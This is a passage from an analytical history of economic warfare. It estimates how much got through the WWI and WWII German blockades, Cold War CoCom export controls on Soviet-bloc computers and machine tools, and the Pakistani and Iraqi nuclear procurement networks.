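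The drop had other causes besides American policy. In February 1917 Germany resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, a practice it had suspended in 1915 after American protests. This deterred neutral shipping and left Germany's neighbours with less to sell. The mark was also losing value, so German buyers could no longer outbid others for neutral goods. Annual figures cannot separate these causes. 1914-1918-Online's *Wartime and Post-war Economies (Sweden)* attributes the steep fall in Swedish trade in 1917 largely to the German submarines.

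The blockade still leaked substantially in 1918. Kramer states that it did not hinder imports of high-grade Swedish iron ore at all. Strøm, who studied the Danish, British and American archives, concludes that the Scandinavian governments accepted severe restrictions but that the Allies never gained full control of their trade. Britain itself was still exporting some useful materials. In March 1918, General Croft complained in the House of Commons that jute exports had risen each January since 1916, and argued that the blockade had been "nothing like complete" (Hansard, 1918).

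The 39% includes all imports, even legal trade with Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, so it is not a smuggling rate. Kramer also puts 1918 imports at a fifth of their pre-war volume. Both figures could be right if the fifth refers to weight, because imports of bulky goods such as grain and fodder had fallen the most. By either figure, the share of pre-war imports that still reached Germany was larger than the share of its cotton that the Confederacy could export.

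German exports fell more than imports, to about a fifth of their 1913 level in 1917. This mattered because exports normally paid for imports. Kramer attributes roughly half of the fall to the war itself, since 5.7 billion of Germany's 10 billion marks of exports had gone to countries that were its enemies by 1917. The blockade caused some of the rest, and so did the German government, which kept factories busy with arms and banned many exports.

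### Why Germans went hungry

Between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition. The death rate among women, which excludes soldiers, rose from 14.3 per thousand in 1913 to 17.6 in 1917 and 21.6 in 1918. Influenza probably caused part of the 1918 rise, because the rate in England and Wales also jumped that year.

Many Germans blamed the blockade for the hunger. Broadberry and Vonyó test this with a short calculation. Before the war, Germany produced about 80% of its food and imported 20%. By 1918, farm output had fallen by 40% and imports by 61%.

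- Lost production: 80% × 40% = 32.0 points of pre-war consumption
- Lost imports: 20% × 61% = 12.2 points
- Imports' share of the total loss: 12.2 ÷ 44.2 = 27.6%

Estimates of the blockade's contribution range from 17.5 to 27.6%. The 61% is the fall in all imports, and food imports may have fallen further. But even if Germany had imported no food, the lost imports would have accounted for only 20 of the 52 points, or 38%.

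The harvests failed mainly because the army took what farms needed. Two-thirds of male farm workers joined up, and the army requisitioned horses. The area planted with wheat fell by about a third. Government policy made the shortages worse. When officials capped food prices, farmers ate their produce, fed it to livestock or sold it on the black market. Experts advised that pigs competed with people for grain, so Germans slaughtered 9 million pigs by April 1915, which also deprived farms of manure.

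The calculation may understate the blockade's effect, because the blockade also hurt harvests. Germany had imported about 6 million tons of animal fodder a year, and all its saltpetre, a source of nitrogen for fertiliser and explosives, had come from Chile. German chemists replaced most of the nitrogen. Fritz Haber had found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and Carl Bosch had turned it into an industrial process. BASF was making the equivalent of 6,000 tons of nitrogen a year in July 1914 and later raised this to 200,000 tons. By the end of 1915, this and another new process supplied 90% of the nitrogen for explosives and 70% of what farms needed. Farms went without the remaining 30% partly because the army put shells first.

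Kramer also objects that much of what Germans called the blockade was simply enemy countries refusing to sell to them. Russia and Canada, both at war with Germany from 1914, had supplied a third of its wheat imports in 1913. The argument is weaker for the United States, which had supplied about 40% and stayed neutral until April 1917. The distinction hardly matters for modern export controls, which are themselves refusals to sell.

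Leakage for particular foods could also differ greatly from the average. Before the war Germany used about 1.86 million tons of fats and oils a year, of which it produced 1.1 million and imported some 755,000. A historian whom Kramer quotes puts fat imports through the blockade at 5,181 tons in 1917. If that figure is complete, volume leakage for fats was below 1%, when it was 39% for imports as a whole. Kramer argues that so small a quantity made very little difference to the diet. But the loss of the other 750,000 tons removed about 40% of the country's fat supply. Germany could feed itself with grain and potatoes if its farms were well run, but it had no quick substitute for imported oilseeds.

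The timing supports the argument that the blockade was not the main cause of hunger overall. Germans had more calories in 1918, when the blockade was tighter than ever, than in the "turnip winter" of 1916–17, though they had less fat and protein.

Germany also tried to cut off Britain's supplies in the First World War. Britain produced only 35% of its food before the war, and in April 1917 ships with a total capacity of 881,000 tons were lost worldwide, mostly to German submarines. Yet the daily food supply per working man never fell below 3,320 calories, compared with 3,442 before the war. Warships escorted merchant ships in convoys, and 99% of the 16,693 ships that sailed in them arrived safely. Britain also bought more from North America, which shortened voyages, ploughed up pasture for grain and potatoes, and postponed building work that needed imported timber and steel. The economist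 Mancur Olson concluded that the German navy had not accounted for Britain's ability to make such substitutions.

Germany was also good at substitution in some industries. Its output of metals other than iron trebled during the war, and in 1918 it had enough of them to make munitions for at least another year. It was much less successful with oil, 90% of which it had imported. In October 1918 Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army group, warned that without Romanian petrol the air force would be grounded within two months.

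### Blockade runners from Asia

German leaders drew an exaggerated lesson from the first blockade and spent the 1930s preparing for another. Between 1929 and 1938, southern and eastern Europe's share of German imports rose from 9.8% to 18.7%. Even in peacetime, Germany paid 20 to 40% above world prices for essential raw materials from this region so that it would depend less on imports by sea.

The Allies had also learned from the first war, and relied on navicerts, certificates that a British official issued after checking a cargo before it sailed. A ship without one could expect trouble on the way. In the year to August 1941, exporters made 68,500 applications and the British granted about two-thirds. Of the ships that needed a navicert of their own, 2,525 sailed with one and only 48 without, according to the wire report *Economic Warfare*.

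Natural rubber grows in the tropics, so Germany could not get it by trading with the Balkans. At first Germany brought Asian goods overland through the Soviet Union, but its invasion in June 1941 closed that route. Germany then had to send fast merchant ships from Japan and South-East Asia to Bordeaux and other ports in occupied France. An American intelligence report, *Blockade-Running Between Europe and the Far East by Submarines, 1942-44* (1944), counts their voyages.

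| Season | Asia to Europe: attempted | Arrived | Europe to Asia: attempted | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–42 | 14 | 12 (86%) | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| 1942–43 | 11 | 4 (36%) | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| 1943–44 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 0 | – |

Other counts differ, mostly in the number of attempts. Weapons and Warfare's *Transportation Problems*, an unsigned article on a military history site, also counts four ships reaching Europe in 1942–43, but out of 16 attempts. The success rate per attempt for that season is therefore 25% or 36%, depending mostly on whether the four ships that turned back or were recalled are included.

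The change was also more abrupt than the seasonal figures show. Three ships from Japan reached France in November 1942. Of the next seven that sailed for Europe that winter, only the *Pietro Orseolo* arrived, according to *Surface Blockade Runners*, a US naval history based on radio intelligence. One of the six lost ships, the *Karin*, had already reached Asia that season and was sunk on the way back. The Confederate steamers were also lost gradually through repeated trips.

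Tonnage fell similarly. Between January 1941 and March 1942, 15 ships left Asia with 101,775 tons of cargo, including 44,450 tons of rubber. Twelve of them delivered 75,000 tons, including 32,650 tons of rubber, according to figures Weapons and Warfare takes from the British official history. The site puts rubber deliveries over all four seasons, from 1940–41 to 1943–44, at 44,000 tons, which leaves about 11,000 tons for the last two winters.

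In May 1943, a London newspaper reported that the Allies had intercepted 30,000 tons of rubber in six months, according to *On the Seas*. In February 1944, a British minister told the House of Commons that four more sunken ships had carried about 16,000 tons of rubber, 10,000 tons of tin and perhaps 1,000 tons of tungsten ore, according to Hansard (1944). If these Allied figures are roughly right, about 11,000 of 57,000 tons of rubber, or 20%, got through in the last two winters, compared with 73% before.

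The wartime press is less reliable on tungsten. *Blockade Weapon*, a newspaper report from 1944, puts the total sunk at 15,000 tons. This is hard to believe, since Japan had promised Germany only 1,000 tons in 1942.

### Why the runners stopped getting through

Code-breaking was important, but it didn't start the collapse. Allied forces caught three of the first four ships to leave France in the winter of 1942–43, though they had not learned of any of those departures in advance from decrypted messages. Aircraft spotted two of the four in the Bay of Biscay in early November. American warships intercepted one, the *Anneliese Essberger*, near the equator two weeks later, and its crew scuttled it. British warships caught two more in December. Weapons and Warfare attributes the change to the Allied landings in North Africa that November, which gave the Allies control of the approaches to south-western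 Europe. Most of the ships lost on the way from Asia had already completed nine-tenths of their voyage.

Decrypted messages made the patrols far more effective in 1943. The Allies had broken the German navy's Enigma cipher late in 1942 and were soon reading messages to submarines almost as they were sent. The German navy had set aside a strip of the Atlantic 200 miles wide, called Lane A, to stop its own submarines from sinking the runners by mistake. When a runner was due, headquarters ordered submarine captains not to attack lone ships in one part of the lane, and the Allies learned where to look by reading these orders.

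The *Hohenfriedburg* was the first runner the Allies could follow in this way. By 17 February 1943 they had read a message giving its name, disguise, call sign and guns. Later messages ordered submarines to escort it home, but a British cruiser sank it on 26 February. In April a submarine captain reported meeting the *Portland*. The Allies read his report the same day and used it to work out the ship's course, and a French cruiser sank the ship six days later. The precautions were meant to keep German submarines from sinking runners, but one probably sank the *Doggerbank*.

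Interception also deterred later sailings. In early 1943, Germany planned to send eight ships to Asia with 75,000 tons of cargo. After further losses, it cut the plan to four ships and 20,000 tons. One of the four was sunk, one turned back and two arrived. If they carried similar loads, about 10,000 of the original 75,000 tons got through. The ships that were sunk or turned back account for about 10,000 tons of the shortfall, and the smaller plan accounts for the other 55,000. The next winter, Germany cancelled every sailing from Europe.

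Submarines then replaced the merchant ships. From 1942 to November 1944, 26 submarine voyages between Europe and Asia succeeded and 17 failed, a success rate of 60%. Each submarine carried only 80 to 300 tons, so the 26 successful voyages together delivered less than one of the earlier merchant ships could carry. Hitler had ordered 20 cargo submarines to bring 20,000 tons a year from Asia, but Weapons and Warfare estimates that no more than about 1,000 tons reached Europe by submarine.

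In the other direction, Japan gave up on importing rolling-mill equipment, presses and machine tools, which didn't fit in a submarine, and tried to sell them back. It concentrated instead on blueprints, samples and technical experts. Much of this cargo was lost too, including at least 20 of 26 code machines.

### Rubber, tungsten and the effect of the shortage

Blockade runners delivered an average of 11,000 tons of rubber a year over four seasons. Germany depended on smuggled rubber for only a small share of its supply, because its chemical industry made most of its rubber, a synthetic called buna. Before the runners sailed, Allied commentators had expected the rubber shortage to hurt Germany more. The Auckland Star's *Pressure on Nazis* (1939) called buna uneconomic to produce and satisfactory only for certain purposes. If that was right, each ton of natural rubber was worth more to Germany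 than its share of the total suggests, because factories could save it for products where buna failed.

Tungsten hardens steel for cutting tools and armour-piercing shells. Germany could also get it overland from Spain and Portugal through occupied France, a route no navy could block. Britain and the United States bought large amounts of the ore mainly to keep it from Germany, as Britain had done with Norwegian fish. Buying to deny is expensive because higher prices encourage more mining, and the buyer then has to outbid the enemy for the extra ore too. In 1944 the Allies turned to pressure, withholding oil from Spain until it agreed to cut its sales to Germany sharply. Portugal banned tungsten exports that June.

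The cause of the natural rubber shortage is easier to identify than that of the hunger in the first war, because German harvests and labour had nothing to do with it. Asia had plenty of rubber, and the bottleneck was transporting it to Germany. In July 1942, Japan put 60,000 tons from that year's harvest at Germany's disposal, and German stocks in Asian warehouses grew so large that storage and insurance became a burden. The 46,000 tons that the Allies intercepted in the last two winters would have roughly doubled the total delivered during the war.

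Even with no losses at sea, the ships that sailed could not have carried everything on offer. Germany had few ships to spare, and Japan would not lend any. Bordeaux could load only two blockade runners at a time, and German officials complained that Japan was slow to conclude the agreement to supply the rubber.

Broadberry and Harrison, in their introduction to *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688*, conclude that countermeasures blunted economic warfare but burdened the target, and that economic warfare worked best alongside military force. The German cases mostly support this. Buna and the nitrogen plants kept the war economy going, but they used labour, coal and steel that Germany needed elsewhere. Harrison (2023) argues that economic and military measures reinforce each other in wars of attrition. In 1918 Germany was running out of petrol and rubber, which its army needed because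 it was still fighting. The patrols that stopped the blockade runners in 1943 depended on bases that Allied troops had captured.

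## Western computers and machine tools in the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, the Western allies tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its allies by refusing to sell it, but they did not use their navies to intercept what slipped through. Tonnage is a poor measure of how well this worked, because a single computer, or the drawings for one, could be more useful to a weapons designer than a shipload of rubber.

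### CoCom's lists and exceptions

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, coordinated these controls from 1949 to 1994. Its members in 1985 were the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and eleven countries of western Europe. They met in Paris to negotiate lists of goods to keep from the bloc. Besides arms, the lists covered "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machines. (Nuclear supplier countries also had separate controls of their own.)

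CoCom was not based on a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, calls it an informal "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their trade discrimination. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, says that only the United States controlled re-exports. Once a French or German machine had reached a buyer outside CoCom, the country that made it had no rule against the buyer re-exporting it.

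Members could also ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s they made thousands of requests a year. In one case the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Such goods reached the Soviet bloc legally, as supplies had reached the Confederacy under Lincoln's permits.

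The export control lists tended to be too long. In the early years they even included typewriters. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers, although The Economist pointed out that anyone could buy them "at a thousand different places".

The United States was firmer about the most powerful computers, which it used for nuclear weapons calculations and code-breaking. In 1973 President Nixon ordered a study of which computers it could safely sell to communist countries. Weiss, who ran the study, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that it found the Soviets were short of both computers and the foreign currency to buy them, so they would probably spend what currency they had on the most powerful models. In March 1974 Nixon raised the limit on ordinary computers moderately and banned exports of the largest.

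### The Soviet shopping lists

Most evidence about smuggling comes from the people trying to stop it. The French obtained evidence from the buyer's side in 1981, when a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, gave them about 4,000 documents. Vetrov, whom they code-named Farewell, evaluated material that the KGB's technology branch, Directorate T, collected in the West. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July.

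In 1985 the US Office of the Secretary of Defense published much of what the government knew about the Soviet effort in a white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. Engineers in twelve Soviet industries wrote requests for Western documents and sample products. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw all weapons development, compiled the requests into lists and assigned each to one or more collectors, such as the KGB, military intelligence or the foreign trade ministry. It also set aside money for individual items, including more than 1.25 million roubles for an American torpedo. The annual fund was about half a billion roubles, or $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power.

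In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors fulfilled about a third of them, wholly or in part. But Weiss, who also read the Farewell papers, reports that Line X, the KGB officers who collected technology abroad, had met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requests.

Both figures could be right, because the annual lists included old requests that the commission had approved again. If a request stays on the list until someone fulfils it, and the chance of that is one in three each year, the chance that it is fulfilled within three years is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The figures may also measure different things, since Line X was only one of several collectors.

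Two other percentages are easy to confuse with these. One comes from a 1982 statement by John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

| Figure | What was counted | As a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 33% | requests fulfilled in a year, wholly or in part | all requests that year | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 67–75% | requests that Line X fulfilled | all its requests | Weiss |
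| About 75% | items obtained through Soviet intelligence services | militarily significant Western items the Soviets had | McMahon |
| About 76% | items probably under some Western government control | acquisitions the Soviets judged most significant | Office of the Secretary of Defense |

The 76% is a share of what arrived, so it doesn't mean that the Soviets obtained 76% of all controlled items. It includes government secrets as well as goods on export control lists. The remaining 24% was apparently available to anyone. Of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets collected each year, about 90% were unclassified, and NASA studies were their most important unclassified source on aerospace.

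The fulfilment rate resembles a per-attempt success rate, but it counts requests instead of shipments. A collector could fulfil a request by bringing home one sample of a chip, even if Soviet industry needed a million. The rate is therefore a poor measure of the volume of goods that leaked.

Nearly everyone who handled these figures had an interest in making them look large. Soviet collectors wanted credit, and the white paper concedes that Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings from stolen technology. The Reagan administration wanted tighter controls. The white paper named no author, but Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at the agency's part in it when he told the recipient of *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, "you may find the graphics and style familiar". Weiss also had a personal stake, because he had proposed a sabotage operation based on the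 Farewell papers.

American officials seem to have believed what they published. A secret 1983 intelligence estimate, reproduced in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, also called Western technology a major factor in Soviet progress in microelectronics and computers. The one-third rate is more believable because it made neither the collectors nor the officials warning about them look good. If anything, it may be too low, because Soviet ministries often requested the same computer through several agencies, and duplicates lengthen the list without adding to what the country needed.

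Some deliveries that would have counted as successes in Soviet reports did the Soviets more harm than good. From 1982 the CIA used the Farewell shopping lists to supply Line X with products designed to pass inspection and fail later. According to Weiss, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and flawed plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

### Buying whole production lines

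A separate Soviet programme bought equipment in bulk for factories. In one year of the early 1970s it illegally acquired at least 142 major pieces of chip-making equipment, including 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces, and the next year at least 98 more. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 2,500 pieces over about a decade, including some that export controls did not cover. It held this equipment largely responsible for shrinking the West's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985.

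Estimates of the trade's total value are very rough. *Theft and Diversion of US High Technology* (1982) reports that federal officials put smuggled American technology at $1.5 billion a year. The white paper puts illegal purchases of hardware at "perhaps billions of dollars" over two decades, which suggests a much lower annual average. Neither source estimates what the bloc would have bought without controls, so volume leakage can't be calculated from them.

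Soviet engineers used the equipment partly to copy Western chips. Their KR580IK80A was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and they reused its part number. The white paper predicted that copying would become harder as chips grew more complex, because an engineer would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and then master the manufacturing steps.

### Richard Mueller's VAX computers

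The Soviets often left the smuggling to independent traders, who worked for a fee or a commission and arranged the front companies, shipping and storage. According to a paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviets paid "lucrative, but not outrageous prices". This suggests a moderate mark-up, though the paper doesn't give a percentage.

Richard Mueller, a West German, was the best known of these traders. At one time he had more than 75 companies in six countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. The US government put him on a list of forbidden customers in 1981, but he kept buying through companies with other names. One of them, Deutsche Integrated Time, bought two VAX 11-780 computers from the West German subsidiary of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the American company that made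 them, according to Time.

The Soviets wanted the VAX, a powerful minicomputer, for designing chips. In late 1983 Mueller tried to send them seven, along with related equipment. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought the machines in the United States. That November, *Computer probe* (The Press, 1983) reported that Swedish police and customs officers were watching four crates from South Africa in the port of Helsingborg. Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment.

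Newspapers valued the seized system at between $1.5 million and $2 million. If that covers everything the authorities took, they intercepted less than a tenth of Mueller's known trade by value, and only after he had been delivering for at least five years. The authorities had trouble even detecting diversions. Time reported that American officials assumed they knew where some missing VAX computers had gone but couldn't prove it.

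The seizure may still have delayed the Soviets. A note on export policy in SAILDART (1985), an archive of Stanford computer files, explains that the Soviets copied American computers to run foreign software and avoid finding every design fault themselves. They had already copied two older American designs and were working on the VAX. They wanted the newest version because it would need the fewest changes later, so even a six-month delay in getting one mattered.

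The trade continued after one shipment was stopped. In December 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported, in *The Nation* (1988), that a suspect had been arrested in Miami for allegedly trying to ship a newer model, the $1.1 million VAX 8800, to Bulgaria. The investigation covered six American cities and eight foreign countries.

Smuggled machines also needed servicing, which could mean contacting the manufacturer again, something a buyer of smuggled rifles or rubber rarely has to do. The Christian Science Monitor article *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US* describes a $70,000 system for interpreting aerial and satellite photographs that had reached the Soviet Union illegally through Britain. The Soviets sent it back to its Californian maker for repairs and an upgrade, and federal agents seized it.

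### Toshiba, Kongsberg and quieter submarines

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the Soviets with computer-controlled milling machines. A shipyard in Leningrad used them to make submarine propellers. More precisely shaped blades make less noise, and NATO tracked Soviet submarines mainly by listening for them.

The companies shipped the machines directly rather than through third countries. According to Galeev and Sastry, the Norwegian licence papers described the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not control. The suppliers kept adjusting the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. The affair became a scandal in 1987, long after intercepting the machines could have helped.

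Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviets down, but it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. In this case, weak enforcement by one member led directly to weak enforcement by another. The French government's excuse was that the French machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

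The Toshiba machines' effect on submarine noise is disputed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* credits them with making Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. But the Soviets were already working to make their submarines quieter with other Western equipment. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's white paper, published two years before the scandal, lists an acoustic spectrum analyser that Soviet military intelligence had obtained for this purpose. Propellers are also only one source of a submarine's noise, and the French machines may have helped to make the propellers. The Toshiba machines probably contributed, but the drop in noise alone doesn't show by how much.

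The severity of the American reaction is not good evidence of the damage either. The United States banned imports of Toshiba products and imposed sanctions on Kongsberg, a much harsher response than to any other CoCom evasion. Galeev and Sastry attribute the severity partly to the brazenness of the sale and partly to American worries about competition from Japanese technology companies.

### What East Germany gained from stolen technology

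East Germany is a good test of whether a communist economy could use the technology it obtained. It had the bloc's most advanced industry, and its spies could easily blend into West Germany. By the end of 1988 the Stasi's foreign intelligence service had about 260 full-time staff in its science and technology section. One department specialised in electronics and another in machinery and embargoed goods. The section's informants included engineers at the electronics firm AEG-Telefunken and an employee of the American chip maker Texas Instruments.

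A Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck lists 189,725 pieces of information that sources gave the service between 1970 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used keywords to match each piece to an industry. They measured each industry's total factor productivity (its output relative to the labour and capital it uses) and tested whether the gap between West and East German productivity shrank more in industries about which the Stasi had recently received more information.

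It did, and the result held when they allowed for each country's own research spending and for how far behind each industry had started. To check whether the Stasi had simply collected more on industries that were about to improve anyway, they used changes in the flow of information caused by informants suddenly dropping out, and found a slightly larger effect. As expected, East German spying had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries.

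Electronics was among the industries that gained most from East German espionage. In 1989 the productivity gap was 416%, and Glitz and Meyersson calculate that it would have been 562% without espionage. If these figures show how far West German productivity exceeded East German, espionage raised East German productivity in electronics by more than a quarter, from about 15% of the Western level to about 19%.

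Estimates for the economy as a whole vary more. The published version of Glitz and Meyersson (2020) finds that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower without espionage. The 2017 version put the average gap at 189% and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. On the same reading of the gap, that lowers the ratio by only about 2%. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends on the method.

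The benefits came mostly from a few high-quality pieces of information and were largest in industries already close to the West German level, as one would expect if a factory needs some expertise of its own before it can use someone else's. Espionage also displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, considers the whole effort a failure, arguing that secrecy clashed with the openness that good science needs. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success. Their data support the claim that it raised productivity, but not that it let East Germany catch up.

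The database is a limited measure of leakage because it records information and can't show how much the East gained from smuggled machines and parts. But copying a machine took a long time even for engineers who knew what to copy. In 1986 the East German computer maker Robotron began developing a clone of DEC's MicroVAX II, a small member of the VAX family. The clone entered serial production in 1990, the year Germany reunified.

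### Kept out or unable to use it

Export controls are one of two common explanations for why the bloc stayed so far behind in computing. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had never built a supercomputer. Line X never obtained the designs for one, and the 1974 ban had closed the legal route.

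The other explanation is that the bloc obtained much of the technology but could not use it well or spread it through the economy. *Hard Then, Harder Now* makes this argument and contrasts the Soviet Union with China, whose firms absorb foreign technology well. Installing new equipment could make Soviet managers miss their production quotas, and they had no competitors to fear if they did nothing. Herrmann (2012), in *Zwischen Planwirtschaft und IBM*, adds that the Soviet computer industry consisted of rival groups in different places that hardly communicated. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all competed for the same IBM computer.

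The two explanations can be combined in a simple formula for a country that copies foreign machines:

years behind = years to obtain a sample + years to copy it and start production

Controls mainly lengthen the time it takes to get a sample, and poor absorption lengthens the time it takes to copy one. If copying takes four years, as it did for the MicroVAX clone, and controls delay the sample by six months, the country is four and a half years behind. Smuggling that eliminated the six-month delay would still leave it four years behind.

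The formula doesn't apply to machines that the buyer uses rather than copies. A factory that receives a working VAX can start designing chips with it almost at once. Without controls, the bloc could have imported more such machines, although Weiss's 1973 study suggests it could not have paid for many.

The best evidence on how well the Soviet bloc absorbed Western technology comes from goods that the West sold openly, because export controls can't explain a failure to use them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the economist Philip Hanson's study of the Soviet chemical industry, which bought a great deal of Western equipment but still depended on foreign suppliers afterward. At one plant, managers made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it said to turn the valve three times anticlockwise with both hands.

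Chip-making equipment, by contrast, seems to have helped the Soviets. They acquired 2,500 machines, and by the Pentagon's estimate the West's lead roughly halved. Keeping more of those machines out would probably have kept the lead larger. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Sagdeev's figure of 15 years, but Sagdeev may have been describing the computers people could use, while the Pentagon was describing the best chips Soviet factories could make.

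Estimates of the controls' effect are modest. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that the electronics controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Hanson concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says the controls plausibly helped, but that the Soviet economy's inefficiency was perhaps the most important cause of the gap.

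That seems right for ordinary computers and chips, which the bloc obtained in large numbers and still struggled to copy or distribute. Controls probably mattered more for the most powerful computers, since the Soviets could neither buy nor build a supercomputer. The East German results also suggest that the two causes reinforced each other, because stolen technology was most useful to the industries that needed the least help. The same leak would therefore have done more for a country with a stronger economy.

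## Nuclear procurement networks

For most goods in the earlier cases, each extra shipment helped the buyer a little. More rubber meant more tyres, and another smuggled VAX meant more chip design. Equipment for a nuclear weapons programme, however, is a threshold good. The programme needs a minimum set, usually only once, and anything less is worth little because it cannot produce a bomb.

The hardest step in building a bomb is usually obtaining the explosive material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Countries that want to enrich uranium secretly have increasingly chosen the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the type of uranium a weapon needs from the rest. A single centrifuge produces very little, so a plant connects many of them in groups called cascades. Iraq, for example, aimed for 1,000 machines. A smaller plant can produce the same amount by running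 for longer, so the minimum number of machines is only approximate.

Missing parts create a sharper one. Suppose a machine needs one each of three parts, and a buyer who ordered 1,000 of each receives 900, 700 and 40. About 55% of the parts have arrived, but the buyer can assemble only 40 machines, or 4% of the plan. If the buyer can't make the missing parts:

complete machines = the smallest number received of any essential part

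Governments enforcing a control need to stop only one essential part, but the buyer can try repeatedly to get it. If customs officers stop 70% of the shipments of a part, a buyer who needs one shipment and tries six times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of getting it.

### Pakistan's front companies

Pakistan's purchases in the 1970s and 1980s led to a bomb. Its industry was too weak to make centrifuges without foreign help. A. Q. Khan, who ran the centrifuge programme, had worked for the European enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s, and he used sensitive information taken from Europe to build a network of suppliers.

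In 1999 Khan told an Egyptian newspaper that the programme had depended mainly on front companies abroad, including some in Japan and Singapore. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) reports that they charged commissions of 15 to 25% of the original price. Khan had reason to make the buying sound easy, but if the figures are right, the mark-up was far too small to deter a government that wanted a bomb. It was also much smaller than the premium Russia has recently paid Chinese sellers.

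Supplier countries did largely close one route, the purchase of complete plants. In the 1950s and 1960s, France provided Israel with both a reactor and a plant to separate plutonium. Albright writes that in the two decades before 2001, countries seeking nuclear weapons had little success buying complete plants of this kind. They bought parts, drawings and materials instead, which took more time and skill.

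Early detection didn't stop Pakistan's nuclear programme. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment work, then resumed the aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan an important ally. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It has never published a full account of what it ordered, received and lost, so nobody can calculate volume leakage or a per-attempt success rate.

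### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq's nuclear purchases are much better documented because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council then ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, compared Iraq's statements with records from suppliers and intelligence services.

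In late 1981, after Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq had bought from France, Iraq decided to enrich uranium secretly. Albright (1997) reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that export controls influenced its choice of method. Iraqi scientists preferred an electromagnetic process from the American wartime bomb project, partly because the main equipment was not on international control lists. One alternative needed many controlled items that Iraq couldn't make, and centrifuges seemed too difficult. The electromagnetic process was easier to start but slow and expensive, and by August 1990 the first plant was at least a year behind schedule.

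Iraq added centrifuges to its nuclear program in 1987 and made real progress only with German help. Its main channel was H&H Metalform, a seven-person firm with sales of about 1 million marks in 1984. In 1987 Iraq gave it a 27.4 million mark contract for machines used to make missiles. When banks refused to finance the work, Iraq lent the firm money in exchange for half ownership. H&H later supplied centrifuge equipment and introduced the Iraqis to German centrifuge experts, who brought secret drawings and reports.

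The Iraqis ordered materials and factory equipment before they had a working centrifuge. They knew design changes would make some of it useless, but they expected supplier countries to tighten their controls once they understood what Iraq was doing. Judging by Albright's account, the results were mixed.

| What Iraq wanted | What arrived | What stopped the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Parts for 50 prototype centrifuges | Enough for research, but not all 50 sets | Tighter export controls |
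| Metals and components for mass production | Enough for thousands of machines, and for some items up to 10,000 | – |
| Machine tools for a centrifuge factory | Nearly enough | UN embargo of August 1990 |
| An automated machine for making rotors, the spinning part | Nothing; it got as far as Jordan | A delayed German licence, then the embargo |
| Advanced laser equipment for another enrichment method | Critical items never came | Export controls and suppliers' refusals |

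Ordinary export controls mostly stopped specialised items with few suppliers. The embargo that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait covered nearly all trade and stopped the rest of the factory equipment. Iraq tried to evade it by sending the rotor machine through a company in Singapore.

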